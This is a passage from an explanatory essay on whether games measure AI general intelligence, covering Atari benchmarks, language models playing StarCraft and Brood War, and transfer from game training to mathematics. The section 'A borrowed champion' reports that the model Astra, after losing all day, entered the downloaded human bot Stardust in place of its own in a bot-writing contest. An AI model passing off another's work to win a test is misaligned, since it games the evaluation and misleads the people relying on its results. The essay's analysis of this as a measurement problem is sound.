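DER, for example, one of the algorithms in the statistical study, is an older algorithm, Rainbow, with different settings. Those changes alone beat the newer methods available at the time DER came out. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) suggests that Rainbow's settings may have been too closely tuned to 200 million frames and DER's to 100,000 actions.

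To check for this problem, Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. They also added *sticky actions*, which repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice, making it harder to succeed with a memorized sequence. Sticky actions did little harm to BBF's performance. BBF scored lower on the 29 new games, but so did DQN, and BBF roughly matched DQN on both sets with a five-hundredth of the practice. BBF's design choices generally helped even more on the new games. These results are good evidence that the method isn't tuned only to the 26 benchmark games. However, BBF trained from scratch on each new game, and all of the games run on the same console.

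DreamerV3 has been tested much more broadly. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it with the same settings to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot control, Atari, Procgen and Minecraft. One network learns a world model, a second estimates how good the predicted situations are, and a third learns to choose actions by training on 16-step sequences predicted by the world model.

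Much of the work went into making the same settings suit very different tasks. For instance, a reward may be 1 in one game and 1,000 in another, and a network that copes with one may fail with the other. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the larger reward is only ten times as big. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks.

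Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 outperforms specialized methods, but on Atari 100k its interquartile mean score is less than half of BBF's or EfficientZero's. On that benchmark alone, DreamerV3 looks like the weakest of the three, but its results are still the most convincing evidence of a general learning method, because it worked in so many domains with the same settings.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-designed rule by which agents update themselves with one that a network learned from the experience of many agents on 57 Atari games. The learned rule successfully trained new agents on Procgen and other unfamiliar environments. This was a held-out test of the learning method, which a rule tuned only to Atari would have failed. A version that also learned from Procgen and a set of 3D tasks was stronger. The agents still had to learn each new environment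 from the beginning.

Getting one agent to play many Atari games is a separate problem. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that an earlier agent, UniZero, performed much worse when a single network had to learn several games at once. General-purpose models that take in images and text can attempt any of the games, but they don't yet play as well as agents trained for a single game, which ranked first on 14 of 16 games in *AtariBench* (2026). Those agents had trained on the games they were tested on, so their lead reflects practice more than any difference in general ability.

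## Language models playing StarCraft

AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II but could do nothing else. Language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to predict text, are much less specialized. A single model can write software, explain a contract and attempt a game it has never practiced. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and hobbyists tried many of them on StarCraft II and its predecessor, Brood War. The models' results depended heavily on how the testers connected them to the game.

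Some testers pause the game while the model chooses each command, and others let the game run. Still others ask the model to write a bot, a program that then plays without the model's help.

Suppose six enemy soldiers walk into the base, and the model needs 20 seconds to work out a response. If the game pauses while the model decides, only the quality of the decision matters. In real time, the soldiers spend those 20 seconds killing workers, so a mediocre answer after three seconds may be better than a perfect one after 20. If the model writes a bot beforehand, the bot can respond in a fraction of a second, but only if the model included a response to this kind of attack in the code. A model could easily do well in one of these three setups and poorly in the other two.

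### When the game waits

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which language models play full games of StarCraft II through text. The model reads a summary of its resources, units, buildings and visible enemies, and replies with commands such as an order for unit 434 to attack building 249. The summary lists each unit after its nearest neighbor, to help the model work out which units are near each other, and groups workers that are doing the same job. Models in SC2Arena command individual units and can play all three races, whereas models in an earlier benchmark only chose broad plans that prewritten scripts carried out.

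The game almost certainly pauses while the model makes each decision. Shen and colleagues treat 20 decisions as 30 seconds of play, or 1.5 seconds per decision, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the models they tested, used about 1,400 tokens (pieces of words) for each. It would have to process nearly 1,000 tokens a second to keep up with a running game.

Shen and colleagues built StarEvolve for this benchmark. It is a *harness*, software that feeds the game state to a language model and carries out the model's actions. A planner proposes a step in plain words, such as building a barracks, and an executor turns it into exact commands. Verifiers check the step and the commands against the rules of the game and some expert advice, and send back anything faulty for another try. The researchers removed these parts in turn and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play 60 games with each version against the strongest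 built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

| Planner | Verifiers | Games won | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 33 of 60 | 48% |
| No | Yes | 24 of 60 | 51% |
| Yes | No | 22 of 60 | 19% |
| No | No | 1 of 60 | 21% |

The same model won 1 game with one version of the surrounding software and 33 with another. Part of the gain came from verifiers that caught invalid commands. But in the versions without verifiers, adding the planner raised the number of wins from 1 to 22 while the share of valid commands stayed about the same, so separating the decision about what to do from the wording of the command also helped. Replacing the small model with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 mattered less, raising the win rate against the second-strongest opponent from 55% to 73%.

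Shen and colleagues then trained the small model further on recorded games that ended in victory. They kept only the actions that scored well on this formula:

score(action at step t) = Σ γ^k · (gain in the player's position between step t and step t + k), for k = 1 to 20, with γ = 0.95

The gain includes the value of the player's units and buildings and the number of workers. Later gains count for less, down to 36% of their value after 30 seconds. Like OpenAI's rewards for Dota 2, this formula relies on people's knowledge of what usually leads to a win. This knowledge seems to have helped, because the trained model won 73% of its games against the strongest opponent, up from 55%. When the researchers trained on all the winning games without this filter, the win rate was only 42%. Shen and colleagues call the process self-improvement, but they also mention distilling data from stronger models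 such as DeepSeek, so the small model apparently learned partly from them.

These win rates are weak evidence of how well the models would play against people. With Protoss, AlphaStar's imitation networks nearly always beat a comparable built-in opponent but were still far below grandmaster level. DeepSeek-V3's wins over the strongest opponent took less than six minutes on average, which would fit an early attack that the scripted opponent handles badly. In one series of 20 games per opponent, the trained model won more often against the strongest opponent (95%) than against the second strongest (85%). That is probably chance, but it would be worrying if a test's results didn't distinguish between two levels of difficulty.

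SC2Arena also lets models play each other, which avoids the predictability of a scripted opponent. The trained small model reached an Elo rating of 1,211 with Terran, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 with a simple prompt. These ratings are rough because all the agents started at 1,000 and each pair played only five games per race. The models also had unequal support, since one ran inside an elaborate harness and the others had hardly any.

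*AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller battles to test models that can read images as well as text. Its benchmark, AVACraft, has 21 scenarios: 12 about controlling units in a fight, five about coordination and four about strategy. Agents can fight the built-in opponent, an opponent scripted in one of three styles, or each other. The model makes two decisions per second of play, and each takes a chain of requests in which the model plans, picks priority targets and reads retrieved notes on the relevant units. No model of that size could finish such a chain in half a second, so this game must also pause while the model responds.

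Ma and colleagues compare these models with reinforcement learning on the simplest battle, three marines against three.

| Method | Practice steps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 40% |
| QMIX | 5 million | 27% |
| MAPPO | 5 million | 19% |

This result shows that a language model can do reasonably well in a battle without practicing it, which is impressive. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is bad at the battle, because QMIX won 99% of its battles on the same map in SMAC-Hard, against varied opponents, after ten million steps. In SMAC-Hard, QMIX received frequent rewards and numbers describing the units. In AVACraft it had to learn from images, with a reward only at the end, while GPT-4o received a written description of the battle with exact health values, plus the retrieved notes.

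Language models that haven't practiced StarCraft have probably still learned about it in training, because guides and discussions of its tactics are all over the internet, and the models learn from much of that text. In Chollet's formula, these models have little experience (E) but very large priors (P), and nobody knows how much of P concerns StarCraft.

### When the game keeps running

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play Brood War without pausing the game for them. The project began with a version of the game that people could play only by instructing AI agents. Some of Swerdlow's friends, who had hardly ever played StarCraft, did surprisingly well by just asking their agent to attack. The agent built a small army and attacked. Swerdlow wanted to know how far the agents would get without human instructions.

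The September 2026 results cover 171 matches, the number needed for 19 systems to play each other once. A "system" here is a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how much it thinks before acting.

| System | Wins–losses | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI), extra-high effort | 18–0 | 12.6 |
| Astra, medium effort | 16–2 | 17.2 |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | 15–3 | 12.6 |
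| Astra, low effort | 14–4 | 25.7 |
| 5.6 Sol (OpenAI), medium effort | 13–5 | 10.1 |
| 5.6 Sol, low effort | 12–6 | 18.1 |
| 5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 11–7 | 8.0 |
| 5.6 Luna (OpenAI), low effort | 9–9 | 23.8 |

An unbeaten record against other models does not show mastery of the game. Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level, and that a human beginner who built defensive cannons in the enemy's base would have won every game. This is an observer's opinion, since no humans played against the models, but the games Swerdlow describes support it. Even the best systems couldn't hold off simple attacks, and they sent one or two basic units at a time into defended bases.

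Models lost many games because the game kept running while they reasoned. Older models tended to play Brood War as if it were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they deliberated. OpenAI's models often sent a single worker across the map to harass the enemy, a tactic that a competent player would handle with little attention. It worked very well here because the opposing model often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and neglected everything else.

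Slow thinking only partly explains how the models performed. Luna acted about twice as often as the unbeaten version of Astra but won only half its games. Astra did best at the setting where it acted least often, although a gap of four wins in 18 games could be due to chance. One version of xAI's Grok 4.6 gave six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a fighting unit. Generating the 11,138 tokens of reasoning in its log would take less than four minutes at 50 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a language model. If the log is complete, the model spent most of the match neither thinking nor acting. Swerdlow describes such games more as failures to keep observing and acting than as bad strategy.

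Coordination was another weakness. OpenAI's models often divided the work among several copies, with one running the economy, one building the army and one commanding it, but the copies shared very little information. The commanding copy would send each new soldier straight into battle, with no information about another copy's plan for a larger army. When Swerdlow gave these models some direction, they became much better at timing attacks and coordinating their copies.

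### When the model writes a bot

A model that plays by writing a bot can use its programming skill and doesn't have to make decisions during the match. LLM Skirmish (2026) used this approach in February, in a series of one-against-one strategy games with five rounds, between which models could revise their code. Its organizers found it strange that leading models could write whole programs in one attempt but struggled to get out of an early cave in Pokémon Red.

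*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) applied the idea to Brood War. Each model gets one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two standard libraries, one for analyzing maps and one for simulating fights. During the hour it can play practice games, read transcripts of them and change the code. The code in the folder when time runs out is the finished bot.

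The first version, published on 26 September 2026, tested ten models with five bots each. These 50 bots played one another, the demonstration bots and nine competitive bots written by people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first.

The second version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), appeared on 15 October and tested nine models, each using its own company's harness at the highest effort available. The bots each faced the same 13 opponents, rather than each other, in 18 games apiece. The opponents were ten competitive human-written bots and the three demonstration bots. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots. Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored between 37 and 39.

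The demonstration bots make these scores look better than they are. A bot that beat all three of them every time and lost every other game would score 3/13, or 23. If the models in the middle of the table did beat them every time, a score of 38 means that they won about 19% of their games against the competitive bots:

(0.38 × 13 − 3) / 10 ≈ 0.19

Even Astra won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. McPheeters adds that real bot tournaments are considerably harder, because StarSkirmish uses only three two-player maps.

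The result is poor in one sense, because the models could practice against all 13 test opponents on the same maps. StarSkirmish therefore has no held-out opponents, and a model could have designed its bot specifically to beat *Stardust*. But the models had only an hour, whereas *Stardust*'s public code history lists 2,123 saved changes. *Stardust* also uses the same map library as the models' bots and a modified version of the same fight simulator. A human programmer who turned a mining skeleton into a bot in an hour and then won any games against *Stardust* would have done rather well.

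Results also differed between attempts by the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 points for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. A spread of 18 points over five runs makes the average uncertain by three or four points, so the three models that scored between 37 and 39 are too close to rank. Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem on Atari 100k, with the same small number of runs.

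The harness and settings may matter here too. Opus 5.5 was level with Astra in September and clearly behind it in October. But McPheeters changed the harness, the effort setting, the opponents and the scoring between the two versions, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their bots were still losing. Three of the other models rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. The correlation doesn't prove that hard practice caused the good scores, because a more capable model might both choose better opponents and write better code. Either way, StarSkirmish partly measures a model's ability to decide whom to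 practice against and what to learn from a defeat. AlphaStar's rating doesn't measure that ability, because DeepMind's engineers designed the league that gave AlphaStar useful opponents.

### A borrowed champion

On 2 October 2026, between the two versions of the benchmark, viewers watched Astra and Claude play each other and human-made bots in StarSkirmish's ongoing contest. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that Astra struggled all day, then downloaded Stardust and entered it in place of its own bot. McPheeters announced a return to Astra's earlier code, so that it wouldn't be "contaminated", and let the model continue.

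Astra's later performance is unclear. Kotzer reports that a few hours later McPheeters said Astra could now beat top bots. But according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked two days later whether Astra could avoid losing 1,000 games to none, and then posted that it couldn't. Both posts may be accurate if they refer to different opponents. The 7% win rate in the October benchmark suggests that Astra hadn't learned to beat the best bots regularly.

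The only evidence that frustration led to the substitution, as reported in headlines, is the run of defeats. People have used the same trick. In 2018, slightly altered copies of an earlier bot, Locutus, flooded tournaments, so Stardust's author added a license condition that forbids people to enter modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent.

The episode matters for measurement because the score would have been excellent but would not have shown how well a model can write a bot, which is what StarSkirmish is supposed to measure. A win by Stardust is evidence only of how well its creator, Bruce Nielsen, can write one. Finding and using the best available bot might still count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, since it achieves the goal in an environment that allows it. The October version gives the models no internet access, which prevents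 this particular workaround.

### Which other tests agree with StarSkirmish

One way to check construct validity is to see which other tests rank the same systems in the same order. If StarSkirmish measured general ability, its ranking should resemble that of a broad test. McPheeters compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

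The October StarSkirmish scores had a ρ of 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of general capability. Astra ranks first in StarSkirmish but ties for fourth on the index, and this difference alone lowers ρ by about 0.1. The October ranking also agreed little with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, although the two had agreed closely in September. StarSkirmish still tracked Vals IOI, which consists of olympiad programming problems, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

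McPheeters suggests that companies tune their models to the best-known benchmarks, so scores on those benchmarks stop reflecting ability, while scores on less famous tests of long and difficult programming remain correlated. This is plausible, and it would be a reason to use obscure games as benchmarks. But StarSkirmish and Vals IOI both require models to write C++ under difficult conditions, so their scores may also agree because they test much the same skill. They may even agree just because their formats are similar, as happened with some of the tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

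With only nine models, a correlation of 0.26 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, by the usual approximation. Only seven of them had WeirdML scores, and with seven models, ρ has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Vals IOI and WeirdML also had the strongest correlations in September, which strengthens the evidence because it means McPheeters didn't pick them out afterward from a long list. But many of the models were the same both times. The evidence therefore favors reading StarSkirmish as a test of hard programming, but it doesn't establish or rule out a link with general ability.

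### Why the models lose

In the same months, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Some of those systems are unreleased and may be considerably stronger than the ones that played StarCraft. Still, the released models of this generation are far more broadly capable than AlphaStar was, and according to Swerdlow, a beginner could beat them at Brood War. A system can evidently become a grandmaster without general ability, and one with a good deal of general ability can still play terribly, which weakens the case for treating a StarCraft score as a measure of general intelligence.

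How much they weaken it depends on why the models lose. If slowness is the only problem, real-time StarCraft mostly measures speed, and the poor results are weak evidence of how well models reason. A model doing mathematics can calculate at length without being attacked. Slowness clearly explains some of the defeats in Brood War Bench, including those that began with a single harassing worker. But it can't explain Luna's mediocre record, Grok's idle 43 minutes, or the defeats in StarSkirmish, where the finished bots react as quickly as their human-written opponents. Speed still matters in StarSkirmish, though, because the one-hour limit gives a slower model fewer attempts to improve its code.

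The interface has a large effect. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a better harness raised the number of wins from 1 to 33. When a model sends invalid commands half the time, its results are a poor measure of its strategic ability. However, besides translating for the model, the better harness divided the task into steps and checked each plan against expert advice. A player with general intelligence might be expected to do both unprompted, so the more of this work the harness does, the weaker a win is as evidence of the model's own ability.

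Lack of practice seems to be the language models' most important handicap. A single AlphaStar agent had around 2,000 years of play, while the models in Brood War Bench had no practice, only whatever they had read about the game. Training on selected games made Shen and colleagues' small model substantially better, and in StarSkirmish the models that practiced against strong opponents mostly scored highest. But lack of practice does little to excuse poor play in a test of general intelligence. Learning a new game from a little practice is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and people get past the beginner stage in Brood War within tens of hours.

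The models in Brood War Bench also seemed to lack some general abilities. They failed to keep watching a changing situation, to stop thinking when time was short, and to share plans between their own copies. These skills don't require knowledge of StarCraft and would matter in other work. But the same models planned attacks much better after a little human direction, which suggests that they had at least some of the necessary strategic knowledge but didn't apply it at the right moment.

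Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same models play the same opponents with the game running and with it paused, and by giving them ten or a hundred hours of practice instead of none. If pausing the game made Astra competent, slowness would be the main problem, but if it still sent its soldiers into battle one at a time, the problem would be its planning. McPheeters has announced versions of StarSkirmish that give models much longer to work, which should at least show whether the gap between them and Stardust narrows when they have more than an hour.

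## Does training on games carry over to other tasks?

If skill at games depends on general ability, practice at games should make a system better at other things too. Researchers can test this by training a system on some games and then giving it a different task. Agents trained on many games can often handle similar new games. Some language models also get better at mathematics after training on games, but it is much less clear why.

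### From many games to new ones

DeepMind's XLand (2021) was a simulated 3D playground that generated its own games. Each game combined a landscape, movable objects, other players and a goal, such as standing near a purple cube. The final agents trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million tasks. They earned at least some reward on nearly all the held-out tasks, which included hand-written versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. A single network played all of these, whereas DreamerV3 learned a separate policy for each task.

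Its successor, AdA (2023), had several attempts at each unfamiliar task. DeepMind kept the network's weights fixed during the test, so the agent could improve only by remembering its earlier attempts. On hand-written tasks it improved about as quickly as human players. This test is closer to what Chollet asked for than any test of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because it measures how fast a trained agent learns something new. But every task took place in the same simulated world, with the same physics and controls, and the agent already had an enormous amount of practice there.

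Commercial games differ more from one another. DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) is built on the Gemini model and plays with a keyboard and mouse. It did better than the first SIMA on two games left out of its game training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. ByteDance reported that its agent Game-TARS (2025) came close to first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games. ByteDance's Lumine (2025) learned from recordings of people playing Genshin Impact. Without further training, it completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail.

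The agents did succeed on held-out games, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than the XLand results. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the developer of Genshin Impact, and Wuthering Waves plays much like Genshin Impact. All three agents also started from models trained on huge amounts of text and images, and Gemini's training data surely included a lot about Minecraft. Success in a new game could therefore come from that earlier training, or from shared skills such as steering a camera with a mouse.

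*Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with an empty memory and clicks on things on the screen to find out which ones respond. It learned to play Slay the Spire and Civilization V this way, and reportedly adapts to unseen games. Because it explores each game from scratch, with a general-purpose model interpreting the screen, this is better evidence that the method is general than that practice on one game carries over to another.

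### Three reasons why a score might rise

Mathematics is a harder test of transfer than another game, because it shares no controls or scenery with the training. But when a language model scores higher on mathematics after playing games, there are three possible explanations:

- *New skill:* the model can now solve problems that were beyond it before.
- *Better use of old skill:* the model could already solve the problems, but now does so more reliably, for instance because it works through each case before answering.
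- *Form:* the model now puts its answer where the grading program looks for it, or simply writes more before answering.

Only new skill would show that games build general ability. We can't distinguish between the three from a test score without suitable controls, and some of the best-known results include no test outside the game. In *Think in Games*, Liao, Gu and colleagues (2025) observed that language models may know about something without knowing how to do it, and trained models to make strategic decisions in Honor of Kings. According to TechNode's *Tencent tests new framework that trains AI models to think strategically* (2025), the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B made 90.9% of decisions correctly after 2,000 training steps, compared with 86.7% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This shows that practice at a task can make up for size, but not that the practice helps elsewhere, because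 the model was tested on the game it had trained on.

### Poker with three cards

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on three small text games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. It receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Since one side often has an advantage, the system keeps a running average b of recent results for each game and side, and learns from the difference:

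A = R − b

R is the result of the game. If the first player has recently averaged 0.4, a win counts as only 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. This drop shows that such scores can depend heavily on whether a model writes out its reasoning.

Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight high-end GPUs for the smallest model. Liu and colleagues then gave the models six mathematics tests, one graduate-level science test and one test covering many academic subjects. As a control, they trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

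| Model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on three tiny games produced a large gain of 10.5 points, 9.4 of them from Kuhn poker alone. Self-play also beat imitation for every model, by 0.9 to 6.8 points. But only base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the usual further training in following instructions, made large gains. Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already had further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Ordinary further training may also provide much of what the base models gained from the games.

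The results on unseen games support the same conclusion. In the dice game Pig, the small base model won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%. The ordinary instruction-following version, without any of this game training, also won 97.6%. Both kinds of training probably stopped the base model from giving poor or unusable replies, since tic-tac-toe can hardly have taught it much about dice.

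Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach reasoning habits. They had GPT-4.1 label the models' written reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game transcripts but only 28% of the mathematics solutions. These figures fit a transferable habit, but they don't establish whether the model acquired it or already had it and learned to use it more often.

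On two of the eight tests, the starting scores are also not directly comparable with the trained models' scores, because the small base model was given worked examples before answering and the trained models were not. The examples probably helped the base model, so the gain on those tests may look smaller than it was.

### A smaller gain on a rerun

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same small model. In their results, the average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. About half of the 4.4-point gain came from a single test, Minerva Math. The score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, didn't change, and the score on AMC 2023, another school competition, fell from 50% to 45%.

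This doesn't refute the original result. The competition tests are short, and the drop on AMC amounts to about two questions. SPIRAL's scores on those tests are averages over 32 attempts at each question, which makes them less noisy. The rerun also seems to have used far less computing, roughly 30 GPU-hours compared with about 200. Still, the size of the gain evidently depends on details of training or testing.

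Feng and colleagues wanted to improve on SPIRAL by rewarding the kind of reasoning that should transfer. In their version, GPT-4 scores a sample of the game transcripts in each batch, the others get the batch's average score, and the training signal becomes

A(new) = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where φ measures how abstract the reasoning is and ψ measures whether it develops from turn to turn. A win that rests on "the king usually wins" therefore counts for less than one that rests on comparing expected payoffs. The average rose to 43.3, so the style of reasoning does seem to matter. But a larger model's opinion of good reasoning is now part of the training, and the improvement no longer comes from the games alone. Nobody tested whether the same rewards would work as well on material other than games.

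### Comparing games with other reasoning problems

Testing whether games are special requires comparing them with an equal amount of training on something else, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *GameSmith*. They had language models write 26 new two-player games, checked each against a second, independent implementation of its rules, and expanded the collection into 336 variants. Qwen3-32B then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The controls used the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, and the same amount of text. The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

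| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| New games, moves only | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Reasoning problems that aren't games | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| New games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| New games, then self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

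Imitating a teacher's play on the new games raised the smallest model's score by 17.0 points, but imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems raised it by 15.3, so only 1.7 points can be credited to the games. Two of the other models did about three points better with the games than with the ordinary problems, while Mistral-Nemo did 5.8 points worse. Most of the improvement apparently came from learning to reason like the teacher, whatever the subject. *Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that read images, which game data helped about as much as geometry or chart problems did.

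The games did have an advantage in mathematics. The smallest model scored 45.7 on the mathematics tests after imitating games and 40.6 after imitating ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic, for example to score a hand of cards. The gain may therefore come more from practice at calculation than from learning strategy.

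Training on moves without reasoning made every model much worse, so learning to put the answer in the expected place was not enough to produce the gain. But this training also taught the models to answer without thinking, which hurts on any hard problem. The result therefore can't show how much of the gain came from writing longer or better organized answers.

The table also helps interpret SPIRAL's gain of 10.5 points. Once the models had learned to imitate the teacher, self-play on SPIRAL's three games added only 0.2 to 1.9 points, and self-play on the new games added 0.3 to 2.8. Even these small gains may be slightly overstated, because the scores appear to come from the best checkpoint in each run. There is also no control in which the models continued with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, so the gains can't be credited to games in particular.

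### Snake and visual mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and had already learned to follow instructions. They trained it on 36,000 positions from the arcade game Snake and 36,000 puzzles in which it had to tell whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In the Snake training, the model saw single positions rather than playing whole games, and it earned a reward for naming the best and worst next moves.

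After training on both, its average on three tests of visual mathematics rose from 47.7 to 50.6. A model with the same starting point trained on mathematics problems scored 50.1. The gains were larger in geometry (from 44.8 to 57.1) and on questions about scenes of 3D blocks (from 54.9 to 81.7). General vision scores barely changed.

The controls for Snake are better than most in this field:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
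|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Rewards for randomly chosen moves | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |
| Correct rewards, no reasoning hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Correct rewards and reasoning hints | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |

With random rewards, the model trained on the same game and answered in the same format, but it hardly improved, except slightly in geometry. It therefore needed correct feedback about Snake to get better at the other tasks, and formatting can't explain most of the gain. Answer length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the model's answers grew longer during training and random rewards don't encourage longer reasoning. A useful extra control would be to make the untrained model write answers of the same length.

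The gain in mathematics depended on hints in the game instructions. For Snake, the instructions told the model to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without such hints, the gain was only 0.3 points. Xie and colleagues state that the model saw no equations or worked solutions during this training, but the hints for the rotation puzzles include rotation matrices and short worked examples with coordinates. Some of the gain may therefore come from hints that prompted the model to use mathematics it had already learned.

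Xie and colleagues also tested the trained model on seven Atari games it hadn't trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the 998 added points came from Ms. Pac-Man. Its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0, and its Pong score did not improve.

Their most informative experiment gave each model many attempts at the same problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

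1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a trained model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the others, while the original model has a 50% chance of solving each of 90 problems and never solves the other 10. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the original model solves 45 on average. With eight attempts per problem, the original model solves about 90 and the trained model still solves 60.

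Results on MathVista, one of the visual mathematics tests, followed a similar pattern. The game-trained model did better when both models had a few attempts, but the original model overtook it when both had many. The same happened to the model trained on mathematics problems. This suggests that both kinds of training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the questions are multiple choice, and a model that varies its guesses will eventually hit the right answer by luck.

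## Tests built from many different games

If skill at one game is weak evidence of general intelligence, researchers can test a system on many different games, including ones it has not played before. Programmers found a way to win at chess without general intelligence, but a method that worked for every game people might invent would be hard to distinguish from general intelligence.

### From General Game Playing to every human game

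Researchers had the idea of testing programs on many different games long before language models. In General Game Playing, a 2005 competition format, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and must play it without help from its programmers. GVGAI later did something similar with small arcade-style games. Luo and colleagues explain that in both cases the solver keeps the same reasoning system when the game changes. But every game has to fit the competition's format, which limits how much the games can differ.

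Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, propose testing AI systems on a much broader set of games, made up of all those that people could invent and enjoy, and comparing their performance with that of human players who get the same amount of play. They call this set the Multiverse of Human Games and give more weight to games that people are more likely to create and pass on. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, covers every environment that a program could describe, most of which people would not want to play.

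Ying and colleagues argue that many species learn through play, and that people design games as small versions of real activities. Good games spread and survive for centuries, as chess and Go have. The researchers conclude that humanity has gradually built up a curriculum of games covering nearly every human skill, from planning to guessing what other people intend. A system that could learn any of these games as well as a person would then need the abilities that people need in the world. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* makes a similar claim for its own, much smaller set of games.

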